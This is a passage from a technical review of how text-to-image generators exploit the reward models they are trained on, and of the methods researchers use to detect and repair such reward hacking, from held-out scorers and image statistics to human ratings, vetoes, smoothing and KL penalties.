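Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, detected reward hacking by checking pictures with two scores they weren't optimizing, HPSv2 and ImageReward. They used Black and colleagues' animal prompts and a one-step version of FLUX, which turns random noise into a picture. Over 500 steps, they adjusted the noise to raise the aesthetic score, without changing the model's weights, and computed the two held-out scores every 100 steps. The aesthetic score kept rising while both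 held-out scores steadily fell, and the pictures developed cartoon-like artifacts.

The result was less clear with PickScore as the reward, on 60 other prompts. Without any added constraint on the noise, performance soon levelled off instead of falling. PickScore may be a better reward, since it takes the prompt into account. But PickScore and HPSv2 are very similar, so they may miss the same faults, and the curves aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

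A simple model shows why similarity matters. Suppose that for each of two scorers

score = quality + shared error + own error

and that training adds a gloss which lowers quality by 1 and raises the shared error by 2. The trained score and the held-out score both rise by 1, so the check finds nothing wrong. If the gloss had instead raised only the trained scorer's own error by 2, the trained score would still have risen by 1, but the held-out score would have fallen by 1. A held-out scorer can therefore reveal only the errors that it doesn't share.

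HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic scorer all use CLIP features, but they can still be useful for checking each other. HPSv2's score fell in the aesthetic experiment, and the two scorers may have diverged because only HPSv2 takes the prompt into account. ImageReward is probably a safer choice because it uses BLIP instead of CLIP. Even scorers with nothing in common can miss the same flaw, though, as HPS and the object detector did with malformed objects.

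Kim, Kim and Ye (2026) relied heavily on this kind of check in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*. Their method, LeNO, trains an add-on network to correct the starting noise in one go, again without changing the generator. They trained a separate version on each of three rewards, then scored the pictures with two no-reference quality metrics, MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA. They also measured variety as the average LPIPS distance between eight pictures generated from the same prompt.

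| Trained on | MUSIQ | CLIP-IQA | Variety, relative to no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.96 | 0.660 | 100% |
| PickScore | 72.67 | 0.719 | 101% |
| Aesthetic scorer | 72.51 | 0.734 | 99% |
| ImageReward | 73.93 | 0.731 | 105% |

Kim and colleagues took these results and some cross-checks between the rewards as a sign of "no evident reward hacking". The two quality metrics support this only weakly. CLIP-IQA is built on CLIP, like two of the three rewards. MUSIQ comes from the same field as MANIQA, which tended to give higher scores to the malformed images in Hong and colleagues' test. MUSIQ may do better, but Kim and colleagues didn't test whether it detects malformed objects, and they used no human raters. They also stopped these measurements at step 800, to match their shortest run, although their settings list 5,000 training steps.

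The paper's other evidence is more convincing. The variety figures compare pictures with each other, so they would have shown a collapse. Training on the aesthetic scorer also raised ImageReward, which uses a different network, from 0.97 to 1.03. A second generator, trained on four scorers together, improved from 0.67 to 0.70 on GenEval, which checks objects with a detector. The conclusion may well be right for training this gentle, since a penalty keeps the noise corrections small. But the MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA scores might not have changed much if the training had introduced errors such as an extra arm in some of the pictures.

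### Measuring brightness, colour and contrast

When a picture has an original, engineers can compare the two to see which property changed, as Li did with libaom's VMAF mode. A generated picture has no original, so researchers average properties over many pictures and compare the averages with those of real photographs, or of the generator's pictures from before training.

Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, did this for four generators trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained each generator on ImageReward at three strengths, 1, 10 and 40, where a higher number gives the reward more weight against a KL penalty. For every resulting version they made 3,000 pictures, three per category, always from the same starting noise. They then measured five properties, with red, green and blue values running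 from 0 to 1:

- brightness, which is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, averaged over the picture
- saturation, the gap between a pixel's largest and smallest colour values, divided by the largest
- whiteness, the smallest of a pixel's three colour values
- contrast, the standard deviation of brightness across the picture
- colourfulness, which combines the spread and average strength of the red–green and yellow–blue differences.

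It helps to track several image statistics at once. Moving a pixel with values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 halfway to white gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Its brightness rises from 0.64 to 0.82 and its whiteness from 0.4 to 0.7, but its saturation falls from 0.50 to 0.22. Someone who tracked only saturation, having read about the garish colours that HPS produces, would think the pictures were becoming more restrained when they were washing out.

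Stronger training on ImageReward corrected some malformed animals and vehicles, but it also made the pictures noticeably brighter and whiter, roughly as if they had been washed out. The effect was most extreme when Beltran-Velez and colleagues exaggerated the change that training had made to each generation step, which gave the worst pictures and the highest reward scores. On one generator, the highest average brightness rose from about 0.6 to about 0.7. Beltran-Velez and colleagues presume that the pictures scored so well because they were so white.

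Those reward scores included HPSv2 and a newer aesthetic scorer, neither of which the generators had trained on. A check using held-out scores would therefore have passed these pictures, even though their average brightness was a warning sign.

The study mainly set out to test a preliminary training stage. In that stage, a second network learns to tell real photographs from generated ones, and the reward is its estimate of how likely a picture is to be real. Generators that went through this stage before training on ImageReward reached higher HPSv2 scores for a similar shift in each of the five properties. Without the five measurements, the comparison would have shown which generator scored higher but not how much its pictures had drifted.

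These measurements can't detect a third arm, which hardly changes a picture's average brightness. They can also miss opposite changes that cancel out, such as half the pictures becoming darker and half lighter. Choosing a reference is harder for free-form prompts than for ImageNet. Real photographs are a sensible standard for "a photo of a koala", but a prompt for a snowfield ought to produce a lot of white. Comparing pictures made before and after training from the same prompts and starting noise mostly avoids that problem.

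Even then, a shift shows only that the pictures changed. Pan and colleagues measured extra contrast after training on PickScore and HPSv2, but found little sign that it raised the scores. Such measurements can flag a possible problem, but someone still has to work out the cause and decide whether it matters.

### Making metrics disagree

Quality metrics are usually tested by how well they agree with people's ratings, but such a test covers only the kinds of damage that someone thought to include. Wang and Simoncelli (2005) gave an example of this test in a talk, using 779 images. On noisy images, squared error agreed with viewers slightly better than SSIM did (0.987 against 0.971), but on blurred images it did much worse (0.774 against 0.936).

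Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, proposed letting the metrics themselves determine the test images. With two metrics, A and B, the contest goes roughly like this:

1. Take a photograph and a damaged copy of it, and score the copy with both metrics.
2. Hold A's score fixed and change the pixels until B's score is as good as it can get. Then do the same in the other direction, until B's score is as bad as it can get.
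3. Show people the two resulting images. According to A they are equally good, and according to B they are as far apart as possible.
4. Swap A and B, and repeat.

To compare metrics A and B, researchers find pairs of images that A scores the same and B scores as differently as possible. If anyone can see that one image in a pair is ruined, A has missed something important. If the two images look the same, B has exaggerated a trivial difference. They then swap the metrics and repeat the test. The better metric is the one that gives very different scores to the pairs people can tell apart more easily.

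A patch of two pixels gives a small example. Metric A is the mean squared error, and metric B is how much the difference between the two pixels changes. With A held at 100, raising both pixels by 10 leaves their difference unchanged, so B is 0, its best value. Raising one by 10 and lowering the other by 10 makes B 20, its worst value at that error. In a real image, viewers could probably tell a slight brightening from altered texture, which counts in B's favour.

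If B is held at 0 instead, the squared error is lowest for an exact copy and highest for a patch made as bright or as dark as the pixels allow. Viewers can easily tell the two patches apart too, which counts in favour of squared error. Each metric detects something that the other misses. Wang and Simoncelli suggest studying the images because they may show how to improve a metric or combine two of them.

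Wang and colleagues' 2004 search for high and low SSIM at a fixed squared error was half of such a contest. Software for running the full contest is freely available. Plenoptic's *MAD Competition Usage* explains that the original method was for metrics that compare two images. A reward model scores one image, usually with a prompt, but the procedure would barely change. Researchers could hold the HPSv2 score fixed for a given prompt, raise and then lower the PickScore, and ask people about the results.

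The search should probably go through the generator, for instance by adjusting its starting noise as Hwang and colleagues did. A search over pixels would tend to find invisible noise, which training rarely produces. A contest like this could help determine whether HPS rewards excess saturation. Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs partly help by showing which scorers give a malformed picture the higher score. But those pictures weren't made to maximize disagreement between the scorers, so they can't show how large it could get.

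The contest has the same weakness as a held-out scorer. If neither metric responds to a third arm on a person in an image, holding one metric's score fixed while raising or lowering the other's will reveal the flaw only by luck.

### Breaking FID and IS on purpose

A cruder approach is to optimize a single score as far as possible and look at the resulting images. Ding and colleagues' recovery test did this for full-reference metrics, and *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) did it for two scores that researchers commonly use to compare image generators.

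Both scores depend on Inception, an older network for recognising objects. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares the features of about 50,000 generated pictures with those of real photographs. If there were only one feature, it would be

FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

The full version has 2,048 features and also compares how they vary together. Lower scores are better. Because FID scores a whole collection, it can detect a loss of variety. If a texture measurement again averages 10 in real photographs, with a standard deviation of 2, a generator that always produces exactly 10 has an FID of 4, whereas NIQE would give each of its pictures a perfect score. But FID compares only averages and spread. If half the real photographs measured 8 and half 12, a generator whose pictures clustered around 10 with a standard deviation of 2 could still get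 a perfect 0.

The Inception Score, or IS, is higher when the network is confident about what each picture shows and the pictures cover many categories.

Yang and colleagues found a way to train a generator directly on FID. As a stress test, they optimized the Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times their usual one. They judged the results with six recognition networks, including Inception. For each network, they divided the generated pictures' distance from ImageNet's training photographs by the same distance for a separate set of real photographs, then averaged the six ratios. A value of 1 means that the generated pictures are, on average, as close to the training photographs as the real ones are.

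| Pictures | FID | IS | Six-network ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before this training | 3.31 | 255 | 13.7 |
| After ordinary training on FID | 0.81 | 295 | 10.8 |
| After the stress test | 2.09 | 660 | 50.7 |
| Real photographs | 1.68 | 232 | 1.0 |

The stress test improved both FID and IS, and IS reached almost three times the value for real photographs. Meanwhile, the six-network ratio nearly quadrupled, and the pictures had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours. A learning rate that high might have damaged the generator anyway, but whatever the cause, neither FID nor IS detected the damage.

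Ordinary training on FID was much less harmful, and the pictures looked better than before. But the FID in that row is less than half the figure for real photographs, which is a warning sign. With another generator, JiT-B, ordinary training improved FID from 3.71 to 0.76 while the six-network ratio worsened from 15.7 to 22.5. That run also cut the generator from 50 steps to one, which makes good pictures harder to produce, but again FID didn't reflect the loss of quality.

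Most scores will probably fail under strong enough optimization, so it is more useful to know how strongly a generator can be optimized for a score before its pictures get worse. Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested their real-or-generated reward at five strengths from 1 to 40. In a typical case, the pictures were closest to real photographs at strengths between 5 and 10. At 20 they covered less of the variety found in real photographs, and at 40 the generator was overfitting to the reward. The researchers chose a strength of 10.

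They also compared several versions of the network that supplies this reward. One they trained from scratch distinguished real from generated pictures with 95% accuracy, yet it worked worst as a reward, which they discovered only by training a generator on it.

### Asking people about the results

People's judgments of the optimized pictures are the most direct evidence of whether a score was gamed, and collecting them can be quick. The table uses ten seconds per vote, which is a rough guess.

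| Study | What people compared | Votes | Total voting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siniukov and colleagues | Filtered and untouched videos | 1,584 | 4 hours |
| Yang and colleagues | Two grids of nine generated or real pictures | 2,929 | 8 hours |
| Ding and colleagues | Outputs of two networks, beside the original | At least 22,000 | 61 hours |
| PICO's developers | Outputs of two codecs | 74,925 | 208 hours |

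For comparison, one ImageReward training run took Beltran-Velez and colleagues roughly 320 GPU hours on the generators that needed less compute. Cost alone therefore doesn't explain why a study would leave out human raters. Delay is a more likely reason, since nobody can call in a panel of raters after every few hundred updates, while a second scorer returns a score immediately.

Yang and colleagues' trained generators beat strong rivals on the six-network ratio. To find out whether the pictures were better or the ratio was just a broader metric that could still be gamed, they asked people to compare them. Seventeen people saw pairs of grids from the same ImageNet category, without knowing which generator had made which, and picked the grid with higher visual fidelity or called a tie. They preferred the trained version to its starting version for all three generators. Even the best generator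 lost to real photographs, although its FID of 0.77 was far better than the photographs' 1.68.

The grids are a good idea because a viewer who sees nine pictures at once may notice that they are all alike. But the question was only about fidelity, so a varied grid had no guaranteed advantage. Question wording matters in general, and probably explains part of the gap between the perceptual index's results in PIRM and PIPAL.

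No one seems to have published a count of how often researchers who train on a score show people the results. Among eleven studies from 2025 and 2026 that used a score to train or steer a generator, five did (Ba et al., Ban et al., Jin et al., Wu et al. and Yang et al.). The other six appear to have relied on metrics and other models (Beltran-Velez et al., He et al., Hong et al., Hwang et al., Kim et al. and Pan et al.). The sample is small and unsystematic, but it suggests that human tests are common but not expected.

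The five human tests, including Z-Reward's, mostly compared a finished generator with its starting version or with a rival. Catching a gamed score requires people to compare versions saved at different stages of the same training run. Five saved versions make ten pairs, and 400 votes per pair would be enough to estimate each preference to within about 5 percentage points. At ten seconds per vote, all 4,000 votes would take about 11 hours.

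An overall vote can still hide a rare exploit, such as the garbled text in Ban and colleagues' study. If a new fault appears in 5% of a generator's pictures and those pictures always lose, while the rest win 65% of the time, the generator still wins about 62% of its comparisons (0.95 × 65%). Someone therefore also has to look through the losing pictures to find the fault.

### Declaring the tuning target

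People who compare video encoders also usually state the metric each encoder targets. Options such as x264's "--tune psnr" make this easy. Disclosing the target lets readers know which scores to discount, though it doesn't detect gaming by itself.

Papers on training image generators often do something similar. Hwang and colleagues plot the "given" reward against held-out ones, and Kim and colleagues shade the reward used for training in their cross-check. Yang and colleagues note in a table that no generator had trained on CLIP, one of the six networks in their average.

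With this information, readers can compare the networks a generator trained on with those it didn't. One generator trained on three of the six networks, and its average ratio across all six fell from 13.7 to 4.2. The average fell from 15.6 to 3.3, or by 79%, on the three it had trained on, and from 11.8 to 5.1, or by 57%, on the other three. The improvement clearly carried over to the networks it hadn't trained on, but the overall average overstates how much.

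Researchers can also optimise for a metric without training on it, by using it to choose settings or saved versions of a model. Beltran-Velez and colleagues disclosed that they chose the strength of their reward using the distance from real photographs, and they also reported measures they had not used to make that choice.

The codec custom is easier to follow because the tuning is a software setting that anyone running a test can see and usually change. A downloaded image generator has no such setting, since reward training is already part of its weights. A leaderboard that ranks generators by HPSv2 is therefore hard to interpret unless the developers say whether they used HPSv2 to train their generator, choose a version of it or filter its training pictures.

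## Which repairs to the scorer carried over?

Engineers repaired gamed metrics in five main ways. They capped the credit for enhancement, added missing measurements, updated metrics for newer kinds of picture, smoothed the scorer and combined several scorers. Developers who train image generators have now tried all five. None of the newer papers discussed here cites the older repair it resembles, so the ideas probably arose independently or came from elsewhere in machine learning. Most of the repairs helped in their developers' own tests, but apparently no outside group has attacked a repaired reward model as the Moscow group attacked NEG, the version of VMAF that gives no credit for enhancement.

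### Capping credit with a reference

NEG uses the original video as its reference. A generated picture has no original, so Ban and colleagues compare it with the picture that the starting generator, with its weights frozen, makes from the same prompt.

They added this comparison after finding that their trained FLUX.2 produced garbled text and drifted towards photorealism. A vision-language judge now checks for each fault separately:

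- The single-image check asks whether a picture is free of garbled or meaningless text. It needs no reference, because nonsense on a napkin is wrong whatever the starting generator would have drawn.
- The reference-based check shows the judge the new picture beside the frozen generator's and asks which is more photorealistic. The judge answers twice, with the order swapped. This check applies only if the prompt asks for a non-photographic style, such as a cartoon.

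If a picture fails a check, it loses any above-average preference score:

adjusted score = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference score in standard deviations from the batch average, and v is 1 if a check finds a fault and 0 otherwise. Garbled text lowers a picture's score from 1.2 to 0, but leaves a score of −0.5 unchanged. Passing a check adds nothing to the score, because a bonus would give the generator something new to exploit.

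Ban and colleagues tested this design by changing one part at a time. The table shows how often each version beat the original FLUX.2. Its column headings give the scorer used in training, then the model that compared the pictures.

| Version | Preference judge, Gemini | Preference judge, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 61.1% |
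| Checks as a veto | 63.5% | 56.7% | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| Veto on every prompt | 55.9% | 50.0% | 57.0% | 55.2% |
| Bonus for passing checks | 52.6% | 47.3% | 41.9% | 41.1% |

A bonus worked much worse than a veto. The generator may have learned to avoid garbled text by leaving out text the prompt asked for, but the paper doesn't show what went wrong.

The veto made little difference to the overall win rate. It may still have reduced garbled text, since clean text accounted for 9% of the generator's wins with the checks and 3% without them. But the generator lost clearly to the original on 234 of 1,000 prompts, up from 204. Ban and colleagues don't report how often either fault appeared before and after, which would be the most direct test.

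The final generator averages the weights of two versions, one trained with the checks and one without. It scored 1,202 in human voting on Arena, compared with 1,190 for the version trained without checks and 1,133 for the original. Most of the improvement was therefore already present in the version trained without checks, and the remaining 12 points are within the margin of error.

The Moscow group could still raise NEG scores by sharpening and adjusting midtones, and the veto leaves similar gaps. It cancels only the preference score, so garbled text could still increase the reward if it raised a checklist score. The reference is also weaker than NEG's, which is the original video and therefore the correct answer. The frozen generator's picture may itself be too photorealistic, in which case the trained generator can be equally photorealistic without penalty. Ban and colleagues trained a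 generator with the checks in place, but they don't report searching its pictures for new faults.

### Adding a missing measurement

VMAF v1 added measures of banding, colour damage and detail that wasn't in the original video. Five months earlier, Hong and colleagues had added a measure of malformed objects, which other reward models largely overlooked.

Their scorer, ArtifactReward, is the one that asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B about unrealistic artifacts and turns the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score. Hong and colleagues didn't retrain the model. They used about 200 labelled pictures to improve the wording of the question:

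1. Ask the current question about each picture and collect the wrong answers.
2. Have a language model suggest what went wrong and rewrite the question.
3. Keep the wordings that give the correct labels the highest probability, and repeat.

One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. Two hundred pictures is a small number compared with the 176,000 ratings behind LAION's aesthetic scorer, but a model that can already answer questions about photographs needs fewer examples.

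ArtifactReward got 80% on the 202-pair test, compared with 68% for the best existing scorer. It scored the clean picture of a bird above scissors at 0.84 and the flawed one at 0.48, whereas HPS had scored the flawed one higher. The 80% would be an overestimate if the test included any of the pictures used to tune the question.

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to five training set-ups. The table shows GPT-4o's average ratings for the larger Janus-Pro, with higher scores better.

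| Other rewards | Realism without it | Realism with it | Appeal without it | Appeal with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| T2I-R1's four rewards | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Realism rose in every case, and it rose most with HPS. Appeal fell whenever HPS was one of the rewards, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

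Results were less encouraging on a second benchmark, which used the smaller Janus-Pro. Two fine-tuned models rated how clear, authentic and attractive the pictures were. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the rating from 0.424 to 0.446, but adding it to HPS and the detector together raised it only from 0.448 to 0.449. The gain in realism may therefore depend partly on GPT-4o's standards, and human viewers would have been a better check.

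Training tested ArtifactReward to some extent, but always in combination with other rewards. A harder test would train a generator on it alone for a long time and have people examine the results. The scorer still gave a higher score to the flawed picture in 39 of the 202 pairs, so a generator might learn to produce whatever those flaws have in common. The tuned question also includes an instruction to disregard "intentional surreal elements", so the score might not fall for a person with a bear's head if it looks deliberate.

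Ban and colleagues' second checklist also adds a missing measurement, by checking for unrequested extras such as the solid wooden horse. The first checklist covered only whether the requested things were present, and nothing penalised extras. With the second checklist, the generator trained on the preference judge won 64.2% of its comparisons, up from 58.9%, although the gain with PickScore was only 0.4 points.

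When Ban and colleagues applied this measurement to every prompt, it removed unwanted decoration but also turned one picture's background into a flat white field, and the win rate with the preference judge was only 60.5%. They therefore limited it to prompts that a language model had labelled strict, such as a request for a spaceship with "no background". The language model and human labellers agreed 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict. VMAF v1 doesn't need this step, because the original video shows what belongs in the picture.

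### Retraining on newer pictures

Metrics that had worked on blur and noise did poorly on pictures from GANs, so Gu and colleagues argued that developers should keep updating metrics as restoration methods change. They designed PIPAL to make this easier. Researchers can add a picture from a new method without having people rate the whole collection again. The new picture starts with a rating of 1,400, and people compare it with pictures already in the collection. The Elo formula gives it a 36% chance of beating a picture rated 1,500, and if it wins, it gains 16 × (1 − 0.36), or about 10 points.

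Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, update the scorer while the generator is still training, and without any new human votes. Their method, Adv-GRPO, uses a stronger generator, Qwen-Image, to make eight reference pictures for each prompt. PickScore scores both these references and the pictures from the generator in training, Stable Diffusion 3. If the generator's average overtakes the references', Mao and colleagues treat it as a sign of hacking and retrain the last two layers of PickScore's image network to reduce

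loss = −log(reference's score) − log(1 − generated picture's score)

where the scores lie between 0 and 1. For example, if the reference scores 0.6 and the generated picture 0.8, the loss is 0.51 + 1.61 = 2.12. Changing the scores to 0.8 and 0.4 cuts it to 0.73. The generator then has to raise its score under the changed scorer.

The trigger resembles the warning sign from super-resolution, where RankSRGAN's pictures got better NIQE scores than real photographs. The retraining is closer to a GAN than to PIPAL, and Mao and colleagues present it as adversarial training, much like SRGAN's.

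Twelve expert evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality 70% of the time over that of a generator trained on the fixed PickScore. The two generators had almost the same average PickScore, 22.78 and 22.82, so the difference the experts saw barely affected the score. The comparison somewhat favoured Adv-GRPO, though, because the other generator had trained without a KL penalty.

Retraining didn't fully repair PickScore. The experts found Adv-GRPO's pictures more attractive than the original Stable Diffusion 3's in 72.6% of comparisons, but Adv-GRPO's image quality, which included structure and freedom from artifacts, was worse. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some of PickScore's bias remained.

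They got better results by replacing PickScore with DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions or preference votes. They kept the network fixed and trained a small classifier on its features to tell reference images from generated ones, updating the classifier ten times for every update to the generator. The resulting generator improved on Stable Diffusion 3 in appeal, quality and match to the prompt. It also beat the generator trained on the fixed PickScore in 93.5% of quality comparisons. Its average PickScore was only 21.90, barely above Stable Diffusion 3's 21.70, so the score didn't reflect most of the improvement.

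Constant retraining makes any one weakness harder to exploit for long. Its main risk comes from the references. PIPAL relies on people to judge new pictures, whereas Adv-GRPO treats every reference as better than every generated picture. If the generator draws something better than the reference, retraining trains the scorer to give it a lower score. The classifier can also learn the references' style. Mao and colleagues used this to move the generator towards anime by giving the classifier anime pictures as references.

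Some of the improvement might therefore come from copying Qwen-Image. Copying can't explain all of it, because people preferred the DINOv2 version to a generator trained directly on reference pictures, by more than 70% for both appeal and quality. But each comparison involved one finished generator. Nobody seems to have tested whether a retrained scorer keeps working when training goes on much longer, or whether the generator and scorer move from one shared mistake to another.

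### Smoothing the scorer

A scorer is easier to fool if tiny changes to a picture can move its score a lot. Gu and colleagues suspected that a similar sensitivity explained the metrics' poor performance on GAN pictures, which often contain plausible details in slightly different places than in the original.

Part of the problem is pooling, the step that shrinks a network's feature maps. If a row of values repeats 0, 0, 1, 1, keeping the larger value in each pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. If the row is shifted by one place, the result is 1 everywhere. Anti-aliased pooling blurs the values before discarding any. If we take the larger value of every neighbouring pair, including overlapping pairs, blur the results with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, and keep every second one, the original row gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and so on. The shifted row gives 0.75 everywhere, so the largest change caused by the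 shift falls from 1 to 0.25.

Gu and colleagues added this kind of pooling to existing metrics, which then agreed better with people's judgments of GAN images. That improvement doesn't mean the metrics would be safer to train on. GTI-CNN was also designed to tolerate small shifts, and it failed badly when Ding and colleagues optimized images against it.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, smooth a reward model without retraining it. They took the idea from randomized smoothing, which makes image classifiers more robust by adding random noise to a picture many times and combining the answers. Kim and Sim use the worst case instead:

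smoothed score = lowest score of any picture within distance ρ of this one

Suppose picture A scores 8 and every picture close to it scores at least 7.9. Picture B scores 9, but a tiny change could lower that to 6. The ordinary scorer ranks B higher, but the smoothed scorer uses the lowest score nearby, so it ranks A higher, by 7.9 to 6. Checking every nearby picture would take too long, so the method changes the picture slightly in the direction that lowers its score fastest and uses the resulting score. It does the same with the generator's weights, following sharpness-aware minimization.

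Kim and Sim first checked whether sharp scores went with worse pictures. While training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, they measured how far a small change could lower the HPSv2 score. The larger this drop, the lower the pictures scored on PickScore (correlation −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). But the measurements were taken at different stages of training, so something else that changed during training could explain the link.

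Kim and Sim then added smoothing to four existing training methods, with mostly positive results. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with one of these methods, AlignProp, lowered its PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, while the same training with smoothing raised it to 21.53. The gains were much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, where ReFL lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37 without smoothing and raised it to 22.41 with smoothing. Some of the figures need checking, because the paper lists one ImageReward result as 1.452 in one table and 0.903 in another. Its human study had only 17 raters, which Kim and Sim say is too few for firm conclusions.

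Smoothing probably also made the training more effective, because it raised the HPSv2.1 score from 24.9 to 32.0 in the AlignProp run. If it had only stopped the generator from exploiting the scorer, that score should have stayed level or fallen. In the same set-up, smoothing over only the generator's weights, which aren't part of the scorer, helped slightly more than smoothing over only the picture.

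Smoothing can't fix every kind of mistake. Suppose a scorer gives 0.5 points for each unit of saturation, and saturation can change by at most 0.1. Then

smoothed score = 0.5 × (saturation − 0.1) = 0.5 × saturation − 0.05

Smoothing lowers the score slightly everywhere, but each extra unit of saturation still adds 0.5. It removes narrow peaks, which are more typical of searches over individual pixels, but leaves the steady reward for gaudy colours unchanged. Generators can still exploit that reward because they tend to learn broad changes in style.

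Ban and colleagues' preference judge supports this view. They trained it on pictures with small random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, plus a little noise, to make it less sensitive to such details. A generator trained on that judge alone still got worse after a while. They didn't train a judge without the random changes for comparison, so the changes might have helped somewhat, but they didn't prevent the decline.

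### Combining scorers

Combining several measures didn't protect VMAF from contrast boosts, because two of those measures, VIF and DLM, rise with contrast. Reward ensembles are also limited by the quality of their components, and their developers often choose the weights by hand.

Simply adding rewards together has a poor record. Ban and colleagues tested an earlier recipe that combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP similarity, and at some stages adds rewards for correct objects or readable text. FLUX.2 trained with this recipe won only 29.0% of comparisons with the original model when Gemini judged, and 39.6% when GPT-5.4 did. Training on PickScore alone had given a win rate close to 50% with both judges. Mao and colleagues combined PickScore with a reward for readable text. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, but PickScore fell slightly, from 21.70 to 21.60, even though it was one of the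 rewards.

Ba and colleagues replace the sum with a method called Pareto-guided optimal transport. It works with four scorers (CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP) and sets a separate target for each prompt:

1. Before training, the generator makes 50 pictures for the prompt, and all four scorers rate them.
2. A program discards every picture that another one dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The remaining pictures form the Pareto frontier.
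3. During training, the method matches new pictures that fall short of the frontier to points on it, keeping the total squared distance between their scores low. The generator learns to reduce that distance.

Suppose two scorers give three pictures the scores (7, 4), (5, 6) and (5, 3). The first two pictures form the frontier, and both dominate the third. Matching the third to (7, 4) gives a squared distance of 2² + 1² = 5, and matching it to (5, 6) gives 0² + 3² = 9. When there are several new pictures, the calculation spreads them over the frontier.

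These targets work a little like NEG's cap. The incentive to raise a picture's scores weakens as they approach the best scores that the untrained generator reached on the same prompt, whereas a sum rewards higher scores without limit.

The targets didn't prevent hacking by themselves. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compared the current pictures with examples of each scorer's typical failures. At step 200 it found the oversaturation and vertical stripes typical of HPS, so the method dropped HPS and went back to step 100. At step 600 it found CLIP's typical blur and pixelation, so the method dropped CLIP and went back to step 500. Training continued with ICT and HP, and from about step 800 the targets were the best of the generator's current pictures.

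The table shows how much these parts contributed. It gives the share of pictures that were better than the untrained generator's on all four scores and the share that were worse on all four.

| Version | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Best weighted sum | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Precomputed targets only | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Precomputed targets, dropping failed scorers | 14.9% | 4.3% |
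| Full method | 17.1% | 2.4% |

If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, 1 picture in 16 (6.3%) would improve on all four by chance. The precomputed targets alone did little better. Dropping the failed scorers doubled the share of pictures that improved on all four, so much of the method's success comes from removing scorers from the combination.

In the viewer test, people preferred the full method's pictures to the untrained generator's in 76% of comparisons, and to those from a weighted sum of all four scorers in 80%. The weighted sum may therefore have produced pictures no better than the untrained generator's.

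Better ways of combining scores can settle conflicts between scorers, but they can't detect a defect that all the scorers miss. Suppose two pictures both score (7, 4), and in one of them a person has a third arm. Neither picture dominates the other, so both can be on the Pareto frontier, and the generator may learn from either. If the extra arm slightly raises one score and leaves the other unchanged, the flawed picture dominates the clean one and removes it from the frontier.

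GPT-4o can catch some of these defects because it takes the pictures themselves as input. Its verdicts matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples. But Ba and colleagues give it a list of known failures to check for, so it may miss a new one.

### Checking the fourth prediction

The fourth prediction was that patches would help and that generators would then partly work around them. The first half has held up fairly well. People preferred the results of Adv-GRPO and of Pareto-guided optimal transport to those of simpler training, and ArtifactReward and smoothing improved scores from other models, but Ban and colleagues' veto made no clear difference overall. The developers ran all these tests themselves, and developers rarely publish a patch that failed, so the real success rate is probably lower.

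The evidence for workarounds is weaker. HPS's usual oversaturation appeared within 200 steps despite the new targets, and PickScore's bias remained after retraining. Both are old faults that a patch didn't fully remove, so the generator didn't have to learn anything new. The poor results from Ban and colleagues' bonus for passing checks may reflect a true workaround, but nobody has shown what the generator learned to do.

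None of the studies shows a patch that holds by the prediction's standard, which requires it to survive several times as much training as it took to break the original scorer. Ba and colleagues' run comes closest, since HPS failed by step 200 while ICT and HP showed no breakdown up to step 800. But ICT and HP are different scorers, not repaired versions of HPS, and GPT-4o did the checking during training.

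A test like the Moscow group's is now practical for reward models. Hong and colleagues have published the code for ArtifactReward, and Mao and colleagues their code and models. An outside team could train a generator on one of these scorers alone, save versions during training, and have people compare pictures from each version to find when they stop improving.

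## Does limiting how far the generator moves prevent the problem?

Developers can restrict how much training changes the generator instead of repairing the scorer. The PIRM challenge had a similar restriction, under which teams could improve the perceptual index only within a fixed pixel error of the original photograph.

A text-to-image generator has no original image to stay close to, so developers usually measure how far it has moved from its starting version. That is a worse reference point than PIRM's, because the starting version may be bad at what the training is supposed to improve.

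Such limits usually reduce the damage. But the generator can still gain from the scorer's mistakes, and there is little evidence that the protection lasts.

### The KL penalty

The most common limit is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Training maximises

average score − β × KL, where KL = Σ P × log(P / P₀)

P₀ and P are again a picture's probabilities before training and now, and the sum runs over all possible pictures. The number β sets the price of moving. The best possible outcome is

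P = P₀ × e^(score / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

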